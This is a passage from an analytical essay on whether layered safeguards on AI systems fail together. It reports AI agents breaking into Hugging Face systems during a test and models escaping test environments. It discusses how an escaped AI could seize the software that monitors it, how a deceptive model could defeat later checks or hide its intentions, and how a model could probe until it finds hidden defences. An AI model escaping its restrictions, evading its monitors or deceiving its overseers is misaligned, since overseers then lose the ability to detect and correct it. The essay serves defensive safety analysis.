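Developers may also miss a failure. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

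Missing records are especially misleading if joint failures are the hardest to notice. When one safeguard fails and another catches the problem, the second leaves a record, but when both fail there may be no alarm. Suppose 100 failure events include 90 in which only one safeguard failed and ten in which both did. If developers record all 90 single failures but only two of the joint ones, joint failures appear to make up 2.2% of events instead of 10%, and the safeguards seem more independent than they are.

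People also disagree about what counts as a failure. In Yang's experiment, a safeguard could pass an action to a human instead of blocking it. Counting these referrals as misses instead of catches changed five of the study's conclusions. When they count as misses, adding the rules to panels of three judges caught 86 missed actions in total, compared with 22 for adding a fourth judge. When they count as catches, the totals are 31 and 21. The right choice depends on whether a human reviews those actions in time.

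AI systems also change too quickly to build up records like those for diesel generators. Yang requested one version of Claude for 112 batches of tests and received an older version for 50 of them. For most of the 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the log. In another comparison, one version of a model missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while an earlier version, tested under somewhat different conditions, missed 21. Still, in every version of the panel that Yang tested, the judges were dependent on one another and the rules were nearly independent of the judges. Some patterns of dependence may therefore persist even when failure rates change.

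Developers can use the failures they notice. OpenAI turned incidents with its long-running model into new tests, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also added new safeguards and reran a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These results are good evidence about known problems, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

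### When one failure disables the next safeguard

The simplest calculations assume that safeguards fail independently, so three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together with probability 0.001. But if an undetected failure of the first raises the failure probability of each of the others to 0.5, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times higher.

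For example, a system that has escaped its restrictions might gain access to the software that monitors it. Dung and Mai describe a similar possibility during training. If a model becomes deceptive before developers apply representation engineering, it might trick the technique or prevent people from using it. In both cases, the later safeguard might have worked if the earlier failure had not changed its circumstances.

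Speed of detection matters because a system that gets past one safeguard can keep trying to defeat the next until someone responds. Suppose it has a 1% chance per day of succeeding. Its chance is about 6.8% over a week, but only about 0.04% if operators stop it within an hour. Testing each safeguard in isolation would not reveal this difference.

Nuclear methods can still help. Analysts include a shared power supply in the fault tree as a separate event, and AI developers could do the same with an AI system's access to its monitor. They could then remove that access by running the monitor on separate equipment that the system cannot control. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case the ones in use stop working, but this helps only if developers notice the problem while they can still switch.

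### The dispute over layering

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that no one approach will guarantee alignment. He favours the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise predicts that no single idea will solve the problem, and calls for safety work both before and after deployment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use the idea of layered safeguards, though Dung and Mai say that DeepMind does so explicitly for misuse by people, which is a different problem from a model with harmful goals of its own.

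Some supporters also argue that an AI system would not know every defence around it, and could not find out without risking setting off an alarm. This gives developers a real advantage over a capable opponent. If one hidden check catches half of the systems that defeat all the known ones, it halves the risk. But the advantage may not last, because developers publish many of their methods, models learn from published text, and a system that makes many attempts can discover which succeed. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a safeguard works.

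The opposing argument is that one cause could defeat all the techniques at once. Nate Soares gives a strong version in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects AI systems to eventually become very good at tasks far beyond their training, but predicts that their alignment will not carry over in the same way. All the techniques that shape behaviour in familiar situations could then fail together, even if they had previously failed independently.

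Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They compare AI training with human evolution. Our ancestors' appetites led them to eat well on the savannah, but the same appetites do not have that effect in a world with Oreos. They think that training an AI to act helpfully now will similarly have little bearing on what it pursues once it is much more capable and has new options.

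They also think developers may make the problem worse by removing its symptoms. In one scenario, an immature AI tells its developers that it will betray them later. The developers blame alarmist training data and train it to stop saying such things, which practically teaches it to deceive them. Adding more safeguards would not help if developers respond to each warning this way.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely such a common cause is. Suppose it has probability C, and that each safeguard otherwise fails independently with probability 10%. If C is 1%, going from one safeguard to three reduces the risk from 10.9% to 1.1%. If C is 50%, adding the same two safeguards reduces it only from 55% to just over 50%. Layering can therefore be worthwhile for systems that are unlikely to defeat all the safeguards, but almost useless for more capable ones.

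Reactor safeguards return a machine that people understand to a safe state. Critics also object that a misaligned AI has no such state to return to, and that combining several methods may not produce good goals if each method fails to produce them alone. If each technique solves only part of the problem, the techniques are not backups for one another. If two such techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, there is a 19% chance that at least one part of the problem remains unsolved.

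This objection is strongest against combinations of training methods. It applies less to limits on what a system can access, or to monitoring that can pause the system, because these safeguards don't require it to have good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a sufficiently capable system could deceive the people who operate the safeguards.

Recent incidents support parts of both arguments. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed the failures of its long-running model, but limited access and monitoring let staff notice them and pause its use. At Hugging Face, monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation, so the failure continued unnoticed. These incidents show that current systems can get past some safeguards without defeating all of them, but they don't show whether a much more capable system would leave any safeguard working.
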